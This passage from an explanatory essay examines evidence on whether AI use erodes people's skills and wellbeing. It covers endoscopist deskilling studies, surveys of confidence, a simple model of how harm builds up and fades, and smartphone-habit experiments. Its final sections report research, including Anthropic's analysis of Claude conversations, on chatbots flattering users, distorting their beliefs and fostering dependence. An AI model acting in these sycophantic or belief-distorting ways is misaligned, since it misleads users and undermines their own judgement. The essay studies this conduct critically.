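Even the month-long trial involved only about two hours of sessions, and part of that time was without the chatbot. The Turkish students had six hours of sessions, including their teachers' lessons. Programmers used AI for at most 35 minutes, puzzle solvers for 20 and the participants in Liu's experiments for less than 15. In several of these trials, researchers tested people within minutes of taking the AI away. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days, or whether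 it would grow or fade with daily use.

These experiments show that people can fail to learn while practising with AI, but they don't measure the effects of months of heavy use. A student who missed a quarter of the learning in every lesson for a year could end up far behind, especially in a subject like mathematics, where each topic builds on the last. But she might notice after the first bad exam and change how she studied, or catch up when she revised. Extrapolating from a fifteen-minute result to a year of lessons would assume that she did neither.

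Comparing short and long trials doesn't settle whether AI's effect on learning changes with longer use. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines the results of many trials, reports no significant link between a trial's length and the effect of AI on learning. However, long and short trials also differ in the material taught and the tests used, which could hide an effect of length.

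For longer periods, researchers have had to study people who weren't randomly assigned. Strömberg and colleagues, cited by Trattner, used 30 months of data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students and estimated that after students adopted AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. The pattern resembles the Turkish result on a much longer timescale, but something else in the students' schooling may have been changing when they adopted AI. Companies' usage records cover many more people, but *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that these records show how people use the abilities they have and reveal little about whether they are acquiring new ones.

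These trials also reveal little about Ruth's reports, because she could already write a good one before she had a chatbot.

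## Testing whether experienced professionals lose skill

To show that a year with a chatbot has made Ruth a worse writer, researchers would need to compare a report she wrote alone before she had the chatbot with one she writes alone now, on a similarly difficult subject. Readers who don't know which report came first would mark both. The report her manager sent back provides only the later measurement, and it may have been harder to write.

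The researchers would also need the same pair of reports from colleagues who never used a chatbot, because everyone's writing might have got worse for another reason, such as the charity shortening its deadlines.

Without a measure of someone's skill from before they used AI, researchers can't tell whether the skill faded or never formed. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) also describes mis-skilling, in which a learner acquires a flawed skill that looks like a real one. To study skill loss, researchers need professionals whose unaided work was measured before AI arrived, such as endoscopists, the doctors who examine the bowel with a camera.

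### Polish colonoscopies before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist looks for and removes adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

The AI in these studies marks suspicious areas on the screen while the doctor looks. Unlike a chatbot, it doesn't answer questions or write anything, so the findings apply to chatbots only by analogy.

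Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. The centres installed the AI in late 2021 as part of a trial. From then on, it switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before installation and the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after installation, when the doctors were still getting used to the system.

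Before the AI was installed, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%). This is a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5, p = 0.009). If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors were missing every adenoma in about one in five patients in whom they would previously have found one. A commentary in the same journal, quoted by Healthcare in Europe (2025), called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

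The researchers told The Hospitalist that a fall in several centres and among most of the endoscopists pointed to "a genuine change in behavior". But the fall was very uneven. According to the published counts, detection rates fell by 12 and 8 points at two centres, and by about 4 points and 1 point at the others. Leaving out the centre with the largest fall reduces the overall drop to 4.5 points, from 24.7% to 20.2%, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 8% of the time. The omitted centre had started with by far the highest detection rate (39.7%). As Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge, a centre that has had an unusually good few months will tend to fall back anyway.

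The study had no comparison group of endoscopists who never used AI, so any other change in Polish colonoscopy that winter could look like an effect of AI.

### Whether the patients had changed

A doctor's adenoma detection rate depends partly on how many of the patients have adenomas. Differences between the earlier and later patients are among the published objections to the Polish study listed in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026).

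An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 35% of one group of patients and 15% of another, and their skill never changes. The first group makes up 67% of patients before AI and 37% afterwards. The overall detection rates are then

before: 0.67 × 35% + 0.33 × 15% = 28.4%

after: 0.37 × 35% + 0.63 × 15% = 22.4%.

The whole Polish drop has appeared, although no doctor has become any worse.

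The invented rates are close to the real ones for older and younger patients. Over the whole study, the Polish doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of those under 60. Age could therefore explain the entire fall if the share of older patients had dropped by about 30 percentage points. But the median age only fell from 62 to 59. Judging from the published spread of ages, the share aged 60 or over fell from roughly 55% to 49%, which would lower the detection rate by

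0.06 × (35.6 − 14.8) ≈ 1.2 points.

The proportion of men rose from 38.0% to 45.4%. This would raise the detection rate by about 0.6 points, partly offsetting the effect of age, because the doctors found adenomas more often in men (30.2%) than in women (22.6%). Together, age and sex explain little more than half a point of the six-point fall. Budzyń and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a regression. The odds of finding an adenoma after AI was introduced were 0.70 times the earlier odds, and adjusting for patients' characteristics changed this ratio only to 0.69.

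Differences that nobody recorded are harder to rule out. On 1 January 2022, midway through the study, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the freed capacity to examine more patients from the diagnostic waiting list, who may have had less serious problems. The researchers couldn't fully adjust for this, because they didn't know the reason for the examination in 35% of cases before AI was introduced and 40% afterwards. Still, the example shows that an unrecorded difference would have to be large to explain the whole fall.

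When the doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than the 28.4% they had found without it a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points, so with similar patients and equally careful doctors, we might have expected a rate of about 36%. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have become less watchful whether or not they were using AI. Or this AI may not have helped much, since Margondai and colleagues cite a trial in ordinary practice that found no benefit from similar systems. The drop from 28.4% to 25.3% could also be due to chance.

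### Lost skill, less time or less attention

Endoscopists do most of their searching as they withdraw the camera, so a doctor who withdraws it faster is likely to find less. Budzyń and colleagues list their lack of data on withdrawal times as a limitation. Science Media Centre Spain (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, who suggests that a heavier workload could explain the fall. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 between two periods of about the same length.

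That increase probably overstates the change in workload. The researchers counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, and many of the additional ones filled time freed by the suspension of screening. The doctors may have been no busier than before, but we can't tell without withdrawal times or a count of all their work.

Another objection, from Margondai and colleagues, is that the secondary outcomes are "difficult to square with genuine skill loss". The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The number of advanced adenomas, those most likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06.

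The objection is weaker than it seems. The average number of adenomas fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or 20%, almost the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate (21%). The fall in the average is less certain because a few patients with many adenomas can shift it. Advanced adenomas are so rare that the 95% range allows for a rise or fall of about half, so a 20% fall could easily have gone unnoticed.

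A better reason to doubt that the doctors lost an ability is how little they had used the AI. During the period analysed, they did 734 colonoscopies with it, about 39 each, and 648 without it. Doctors with decades of experience probably wouldn't become much worse at recognising an adenoma within a few months while still doing almost half their examinations unaided.

Attention can change much faster than skill. A doctor who is used to seeing a mark around anything suspicious may search less actively, even on days without the marks. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. They suggest that the endoscopists in their own study may have become less motivated and focused. Patients would be harmed either way, but a doctor can correct a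 lapse of attention as soon as she notices it, while regaining a lost skill takes practice.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the journal by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), offers a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere. An endoscopist might spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They argue that this becomes dangerous if nobody maintains the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. Their explanation is plausible, but the Polish study didn't measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else.

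In a reply printed with the letters, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their study "hypothesis-generating" and say the field needs high-quality trials to determine whether the effect is real. Their reply doesn't cover the differences between patients or the missing withdrawal times, though they had acknowledged both in the original article. It is much more cautious than their comments to The Hospitalist and fits the evidence better.

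### Studies that found no loss

Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish study, also worked on a Norwegian trial that found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The table gives the percentage of examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind) measuring 5 mm or more.

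| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last periods. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp in the last period, after AI, were 0.93 times the odds in the first. The 95% range was 0.76 to 1.12, which corresponds to a final rate between about 23% and 31%. The Norwegian data count against a fall as large as the Polish estimate, which would have taken the rate to about 21%, but a smaller fall would be compatible with both studies.

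The studies also measured different things. According to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, many of the extra adenomas that doctors find with AI are tiny. If doctors come to rely on AI mainly for these, a measure that ignores polyps under 5 mm could miss their loss of skill. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

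Like the Polish study, the Norwegian one had no group that worked without AI throughout. Inexperienced endoscopists would normally improve with practice, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven endoscopists also did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last period.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a study from a single centre in Japan, also found no loss of skill. It analysed 4,712 colonoscopies from 2021 to 2023, after matching patients examined with and without AI. The centre had installed AI in half of its examination rooms, so its 53 doctors (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026) alternated between working with and without it, much as in Poland, but for three years. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI continued to improve in their unaided examinations, while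 those with lower starting rates showed no significant change.

If alternating between working with and without AI erodes skill, three years should have been enough for the loss to appear. But the researchers didn't assign patients at random, so the matched groups may have differed. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that endoscopists found significantly more invasive cancers in the patients they examined without AI. They suggest that AI may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team answer that the cancers were large, averaging about 2 cm, so unrecorded differences between the patients are a more likely explanation. If so, changes in the mix of patients over the three years could also have hidden a fall in skill.

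Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that endoscopists who had trained with AI later performed better on measures of quality than those trained conventionally. But there were only six of them, and the study concerns how people acquire the skill, not whether experts lose it.

Together, the colonoscopy studies make a large and general loss of skill unlikely, but they don't rule out a small loss, or a larger one in some workplaces. A stronger test would randomly choose some centres to receive AI a year later than others, and compare examinations done without AI in both groups over that year. Changes such as the suspension of screening would then affect both groups.

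Skill loss is harder to measure outside medicine because few jobs have an outcome as easy to count as detected adenomas. In software engineering, Margondai and colleagues describe the evidence as limited to programmers' own reports and industry records of code. The code records show what programmers produce with the tools they have, but not how well they would work without them.

Margondai and colleagues discuss an experiment in which 54 people wrote essays with a chatbot, with a search engine or unaided. In the first session, 83% of the chatbot users couldn't accurately quote from the essay they had just written. They may not have paid much attention to the text, but this doesn't show that they had become worse writers. To test lawyers or report writers, researchers would have to set comparable tasks before and after a period of chatbot use, and ask experts to mark the work blind.

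### Confidence is not a measure of skill

Asking professionals about their thinking is much easier than testing it. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 times they had used generative AI. According to a summary by Margondai and colleagues, people with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking.

This could be an early sign of skill loss, because people who stop checking an AI's work also stop practising that skill. But it could equally reflect good judgement. Ruth may trust a chatbot to alphabetise a list and barely glance at the result, but distrust its summary of a new housing law and read every line. Her answers would show the same link between confidence and critical thinking, even though she had lost no skill. The survey didn't test people's unaided work, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

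In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German technical institute three times over about six months. They also gave participants four mathematical problems of increasing difficulty and compared their confidence with their accuracy. The share of correct answers was 95.2% on the easiest problem and 47.8% on the hardest, where participants' confidence in their answers exceeded their accuracy by 34.6 percentage points.

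The fall from 95.2% to 47.8% is a difference between easy and hard problems, so it doesn't show a decline over time. The answers also don't measure unaided skill, because participants could use ChatGPT. Only 21, 36 and 23 people took part in the three surveys, and they weren't all the same people. With no comparison group or significance tests, the study can't show whether AI changed anyone's ability. It does suggest that people who use a chatbot on a hard problem may be much too sure of the result.

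People misjudge their own performance without AI, too. Tsim and colleagues cite a 2019 study of 157 first-year medical students who examined simulated patients, in which at least 95% overestimated how well they had done. They also cite research in which people who relied more on an AI became worse at detecting its mistakes but no less confident. Ruth could therefore lose skill without noticing, or believe she had lost it when she hadn't, because her own first drafts now look clumsy beside the chatbot's.

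### Autopilots and skills that go unused

Pilots have faced this problem for much longer. Margondai and colleagues summarise a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, which found that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. But Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite a 2016 study as evidence that too much automation had reduced pilots' manual skills. The findings differ on which skills fade, but both studies suggest that even trained professionals can lose some of the skills they stop practising.

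If Casner's result carried over to writing, Ruth might still write fluent sentences but be slower to notice that an argument doesn't follow or to decide what a report should put first. Her manager would find this decline harder to spot than bad grammar.

Other tools have had different effects. People who habitually used satellite navigation had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years, according to research cited by Margondai and colleagues, although a failing sense of direction may also lead people to use it more. Calculators improved students' mathematical skills in two meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies. Margondai and colleagues hypothesize that chatbots might do more harm than calculators because they take over composing ideas as well as arithmetic.

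If skills fade because people don't use them, practice should help. Van de Sande's team recommend that hospitals schedule periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separately track doctors' performance with and without it. They propose this as a precaution and don't report a trial of it.

The Norwegian data could provide a first test of whether experienced doctors are rusty when they stop using AI and then recover with practice. The doctors there stopped using AI altogether, and the experienced ones then did about 170 colonoscopies each without it, so the average for the whole period could have hidden an early dip in performance. The Polish doctors kept returning to AI, so they never had such a long stretch of unaided work. Pedersen and colleagues could look for a dip by comparing each doctor's first 20 colonoscopies after AI with the later ones. Six experienced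 doctors would provide only 120 early examinations, enough to reveal a large dip but not a small one.

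## Testing whether harm builds up with continued use

How quickly doctors regain a skill after they stop using AI is part of a wider question about how fast the effects of use build up and fade. A four-week trial can show nearly all of a harm that builds up within days, but only a small part of one that takes a year to develop. We can use a simple model to calculate how much of a harm a trial of a given length would miss.

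### A stock that grows and fades

Suppose each day of chatbot use adds an amount x to a stock S, and a fraction r of the stock remains from one day to the next. On day t the stock is

S(t) = r S(t − 1) + x,

and harm is proportional to the stock. For Ruth, the stock might be how far she has drifted from her colleagues. Every day she asks the chatbot instead of them adds a little, and some of the distance closes by itself because they still chat in the kitchen.

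If she starts from zero, the stock is x after one day and x + rx after two. After T days it is

S(T) = x(1 + r + r² + … + rᵀ⁻¹) = x(1 − rᵀ) / (1 − r).

As T grows, rᵀ shrinks towards zero and the stock levels off at x / (1 − r), where the amount that fades each day equals the amount she adds. Dividing S(T) by this limit gives 1 − rᵀ, the share of the long-run effect reached by day T.

| | r = 0.9 | r = 0.99 |
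|---|---|---|
| Time for half the stock to fade without use | About 7 days | About 69 days |
| Share of the long-run effect reached in a 28-day trial | 95% | 25% |
| Share of the stock left after 14 days without use | 23% | 87% |
| Long-run effect if a 28-day trial finds 0.04 SD | 0.04 SD | 0.16 SD |

Losing 10% of the stock a day instead of 1% therefore changes the interpretation of the same trial result by a factor of four. These values of r are only illustrations, and none of the chatbot studies discussed so far estimates r.

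The same arithmetic applies to giving up a chatbot. After years of heavy use, a person's stock should be near its ceiling, and two weeks without use would remove 77% of it if r is 0.9, or 13% if r is 0.99. Zhao and colleagues found that a two-week break reduced loneliness by about 0.10 SD. If the whole reduction came from a fading stock, the total harm before the break would have been 0.13 SD if r is 0.9, or 0.76 SD if r is 0.99.

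### How economists measured the persistence of a habit

The economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated a model of this kind for smartphone apps in *Digital Addiction* (2021; journal version 2022). They recruited about 2,000 American adults and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They define addiction as a combination of habit, in which use today increases the desire to use tomorrow, and poor self-control, in which people use more than they would have chosen in advance.

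To separate habit from lack of self-control, the researchers made two independent random assignments. They paid a quarter of the participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of these apps over three weeks. Participants have no financial reason to hold back after the payments stop, so use that stays low is a sign of a weakened habit. The researchers also gave 60% of participants a feature for setting daily time limits on their own phones. Someone with perfect self-control has no reason to set a limit that will lock her out of Facebook, so setting one suggests a lack of self-control.

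The payments cut use by 56 minutes a day. The paid group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the others in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that. Giving people the option to set limits cut use by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks.

We might conclude that 12/19, or 63%, of the habit survives from one three-week period to the next. This is too high, because the 19 minutes people saved in the first period after the payments weakened their habit further. A cut in one period reduced use in the next by 19/56, or 34%, of its size, so those 19 minutes account for 0.34 × 19 ≈ 6.4 of the later 12. The other 5.6 minutes are what remained of the original effect, and

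5.6 / 19 ≈ 0.29.

Allcott and colleagues get 0.299 with unrounded figures. If 30% of a habit survives three weeks, r is about 0.94 a day. At that value, a 28-day trial would show 80% of the long-run effect, and 45% of the stock would remain after 14 days without use. But the estimate is sensitive to small errors. If the last gap had been 10 minutes instead of 12, the share surviving three weeks would have been about 19%, and if it had been 14 minutes, about 40%.

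Their model also predicted that limits would cut use by more and more, because people's habits would weaken as they used the apps less. Instead the effect shrank slightly. The researchers suggest that people may have become less motivated to keep their limits, or that habits may respond differently to limits than to payments. The failed prediction casts some doubt on their best-known result, that people would use these apps 31% less (48 minutes a day) without self-control problems. Limits reduced use by 24 minutes a day at first, and the estimate is twice that because it includes the growth they expected but didn't observe.

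A larger problem with borrowing their value of r is that they measured how long people's desire to use the apps lasts, while the claim about chatbots concerns harm. Desire and harm could fade at very different speeds. In a policy brief, also titled *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) point out that a habit doesn't by itself make people worse off, since it may reflect learning or investment. For example, someone might use a chatbot more each month because she has got better at asking questions, and that growing habit may not harm her. The experiment couldn't show whether the accumulated habit itself made people's lives better or worse.

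### Tests for the four meanings of accumulation

"Harm builds up" can mean that more use per day does more harm. In the model, doubling x doubles the stock on every day, whatever the value of r, so researchers can test this claim by randomly assigning people different daily amounts. The smartphone experiment illustrates what a result might look like. Payments led one group to cut its use by 56 minutes a day, and its well-being rose by 0.09 SD. Limits led another group to cut 22 minutes a day, and its well-being rose by 0.04 SD. The improvement per minute was nearly the same in both groups, as the model implies, although the 0.04 SD rise could be due to chance.

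No trial discussed so far assigned people to use a chatbot for very different numbers of minutes. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk and colleagues instead varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship. People liked a moderate level best and became most attached at that level, while the highest level put some of them off. A trial with only the lowest and highest levels would have missed this peak. If the effects of minutes of use also peak at a moderate level, researchers will need to compare at least three amounts of use.

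Another claim is that the same daily use does more harm the longer it lasts. Researchers can test this by measuring randomly assigned groups repeatedly and checking whether the gap between them widens. In the model, the gap on day 28 is 1 + r¹⁴ times the gap on day 14, which is 1.23 times if r is 0.9 and 1.87 times if r is 0.99. The model also predicts that a share r¹⁴ of the harm will remain two weeks after people stop, so one trial could test whether both predictions hold for the same r. If the gap were 0.04 SD on day 14 and 0.06 SD on day 28, r¹⁴ would be 0.5, and if people then stopped, 0.03 SD should remain on day 42.

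Such a trial would have to be enormous. With 5,000 people in each group, the standard error of each estimate is about 0.02 SD, or somewhat less after adjusting for starting scores. If the effect on day 28 is 0.04 SD, the effect on day 14 should be 0.033 SD when r is 0.9 and 0.021 SD when it is 0.99. Even a trial as large as the French one would be too small to distinguish reliably between those two day-14 effects.

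Kirk and colleagues did find a widening gap in separation distress, measured by how sad people felt each week when their conversations ended. Distress rose by about 2 points a week on a 100-point scale across all versions of the chatbot, and faster with warmer ones. But most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. An effect that builds up from near zero and gradually fades would grow fastest at the beginning and then level off, so the approaching end of the trial explains the timing better than a steady build-up does. In the deactivation experiment, the gap in socialising also widened over two weeks, which fits a built-up effect that fades gradually, but the trial was too short to show whether the gap would level off.

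To find out whether harm remains after people stop using a chatbot, researchers have to assign some people to use one, end that use, and measure everyone again later, preferably more than once. The adoption trials mostly stopped measuring when the conversations ended. The Polish endoscopists kept returning to AI, so their results can't show how long any loss would last without it. Zhao and colleagues followed people for two weeks after their break, but participants could use AI again by then, so the follow-up measures how long the benefit of a break lasts. If everyone had returned to their old habits, the benefit under the model would have shrunk to between 23% and 87% of its original size, depending on r. The estimates were too imprecise to show whether it did.

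The hardest claim to test is that many sessions that each seem harmless can together cause harm. A second trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which 1,506 people had only one conversation each, comes closest to testing it. A month later, people assigned to warm versions wanted AI companionship about as much as people assigned to cold ones. The difference was 1.3 points out of 100, which could easily be due to chance. In the main trial, it was 5.8 points after four weeks of weekday conversations.

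This looks like small effects adding up, but the two groups also differed in how recently they had talked to the chatbot. The daily users answered at the end of their month of conversations, and the others answered a month after their only one. The result from one conversation also doesn't show that a single session has no effect. If 20 conversations contributed equally to a 5.8-point change, each would add 0.29 points, far too little for a trial of 1,506 people to detect. A better design would randomly assign people to have one, five or 20 conversations, have everyone finish on the same day, and question them all a week later.

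The two trials also show why it matters what researchers count as harm. After a month, people who had discussed emotional subjects had slightly worse emotional health than people who had discussed politics (0.06 SD), while a single conversation made no such difference. But the emotional group was doing about as well as the people who had had only one conversation. Talking about politics may have helped, in which case the emotional conversations did no damage and people merely missed a benefit. (Kirk and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to one trial or the other, so this comparison is less reliable than those within each trial.)

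Harm may also begin only when the stock passes a threshold. Suppose each session adds 1 to Ruth's stock, r is 0.9, and her friends stop inviting her out once the stock reaches 12. With one session a day, her stock never exceeds 10, so her friends keep inviting her. With two a day, it passes 12 on the ninth day. Both amounts would look harmless in a one-week trial, and a month-long trial of only one session a day would not reveal the harm from two. To detect a threshold, researchers need to test several daily amounts and measure the effects on several dates.

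### Why account age is weak evidence

Zhao and colleagues found that people with older ChatGPT accounts benefited more from the break. This is the only result from the deactivation experiment that directly links how long someone has used a chatbot to loneliness, and it might seem to show harm building up over years.

The simple model can't easily explain both a harm that takes years to build up and a benefit that appears within two weeks of stopping. If r, the share of the stock that remains after each day, is 0.99, the stock reaches 97% of its ceiling within a year, so a three-year-old account should have almost the same effect as a one-year-old account. Account age would matter much more if r were 0.999, because the stock would be at 31% of its ceiling after one year and 67% after three. But two weeks without AI would then remove only 1.4% of the stock, and people would hardly feel any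 better.

Two processes with different speeds could explain both. Over several years, Ruth might take more and more kinds of question to the chatbot, and so miss more conversations with people each day. The loneliness from each missed conversation might still fade within days. If so, the routine takes years to form, but a user who breaks it can feel better quickly.

The result may also be unrelated to length of use, because the researchers randomly assigned the break but not the age of the account. For example, early users may have been more likely to work alone at a computer, and people who do might benefit more from any change of routine, such as two weeks without YouTube.

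Account age is also a poor measure of exposure. Participants reported it themselves, and it includes months when they hardly used ChatGPT. An employer could provide a fairer comparison by introducing a chatbot in some offices, chosen at random, a year before the rest. Researchers could later ask everyone to give it up for two weeks and see whether people in the offices that got it first benefited more from the break.

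### Ratings at the time and later judgements

Users might notice a slowly growing harm before researchers can measure it. Researchers can test this by comparing how people rate their conversations at the time with what they think of them later.

Kirk and colleagues had each participant rate the same version of the chatbot after every session for a month. After the first session, people rated the warmer, relationship-seeking versions as more engaging than the colder ones by 11 points out of 100. By the twentieth session, the gap had fallen to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more than they had at first. They never rated the warm versions as significantly more helpful. A company that asked people to rate only one conversation would overestimate how much they would enjoy a warm chatbot after a month.

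People assigned to warm versions of the chatbot ended the month more interested in AI companionship than people assigned to cold ones, even though their enjoyment had declined. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a separation of wanting from liking, a pattern researchers also study in drug use and gambling.

The researchers classified 23% of participants as showing signs of "dependency formation" because their distress at separation grew while their liking for the chatbot fell. But if the classification depends on whether each rating rose or fell, about a quarter of people would fit it if both ratings moved at random. The comparison between randomly assigned versions of the chatbot is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 given a warm version instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 among those who also discussed emotional subjects.

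#### Anthropic's analysis of disempowering conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, looked for regret in users' own conversations. For *Who's in Charge?*, they analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They call a conversation disempowering if it leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. They usually couldn't see what happened afterwards, so they mainly had a language model judge whether a conversation could have these effects. For example, some users asked for the exact wording of every message to a romantic interest and apparently sent whatever Claude wrote.

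Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude could have severely distorted someone's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, and found that users had acted against their values in about 0.018% of conversations, or roughly 270 of the 1.5 million. Some had sent messages Claude drafted, then wrote back that they "should have listened to my own intuition". These figures are uncertain because the language model that rated the conversations made mistakes. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels.

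Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs because of Claude. The share was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice or judgements in ways that conflicted with their values.

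The last finding partly results from the method. The researchers used expressions of regret as one way to identify such actions, so they had selected conversations in which people were already complaining. They also didn't follow users from one conversation to the next, so the rating and the regret both come from the same conversation. Suppose Ruth asks Claude to draft a reply to a friend's irritable message, likes it, and gives it a thumbs-up. The friend is hurt, and on Saturday Ruth wishes she had phoned instead. Unless she returns to that conversation to say so, the researchers will count her as a satisfied user.

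#### Flattery and the wish to return

High ratings for harmful conversations matter because developers train chatbots on people's preferences. One known result is sycophancy, in which a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. Sycophancy was the most common way Claude risked distorting people's beliefs. Sharma and colleagues also cite an experiment by Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), in which people who discussed real conflicts with a sycophantic AI became less willing to repair the relationship. The paper's title says that sycophantic AI also promotes dependence. A user could therefore enjoy the support, return for more, and have more and more unresolved quarrels to discuss.

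Anthropic's researchers tested whether training on preferences would make disempowering replies more common. They generated 32 replies from Claude to each of 360 invented prompts designed to invite such replies, then selected among them using a preference model, a program that predicts which reply people would prefer. Selecting more strongly for high scores barely changed the share of disempowering replies. On these prompts, training with such a program wouldn't have created or removed the problem.

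### Whether regret proves harm

Regret is evidence of harm, but people can regret the right decision. If Ruth's friend had already decided to end the friendship, a phone call would have made no difference, and Ruth would be wrong to blame the draft. She may also regret the hours she spends with a chatbot because she has read that they are bad for her.

People's willingness to pay for limits on their own use is more convincing evidence than what they say. In the smartphone experiment, people who had the time-limit feature were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep it for another three weeks. This suggests that they wanted to use the apps less and didn't trust themselves to do so. But people can want to use a product less and still be better off with it than without it. Most participants said that their phones made their lives better. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs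 American social media users about $20 billion a year, and they cite estimates that individual platforms provide between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in value.

A lack of regret doesn't prove that users were unharmed. Most of the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still held those beliefs, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes. They judged the conversations by beliefs that the conversations had encouraged. Ruth's case is less dramatic, but she may feel no regret because she never learns about the lunches that would have happened.

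Continuing to use a chatbot doesn't show approval either. The smartphone users predicted quite accurately that cutting back would weaken their habit. But when they knew they would be paid to use their phones less starting in three weeks, they cut their use beforehand by only about an eighth as much as the researchers would expect from someone who planned ahead. People can foresee the harm from a habit and still ignore it in their daily choices.

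But if neither satisfaction nor continued use is evidence against harm, a critic could claim that any contented user is being harmed without noticing. To avoid this, researchers need evidence that doesn't depend on the user's opinion of the chatbot, such as how often she sees friends or how well she writes without help. Her opinion still matters in deciding whether a change is a loss. For example, Sharma and colleagues say that someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS may not be disempowered at all.

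Researchers could combine the two by showing people the measurements before asking for their verdict. Ruth could see how often she met her friends before and after she started using the chatbot, along with blind marks for reports she wrote alone in both years. If she then said she would rather have her old evenings back, she would be basing her regret on those measurements as well as one bad Saturday. If she preferred the chatbot and didn't mind writing worse without it, her own loss might be small, but the charity's tenants could still suffer when the chatbot was down.
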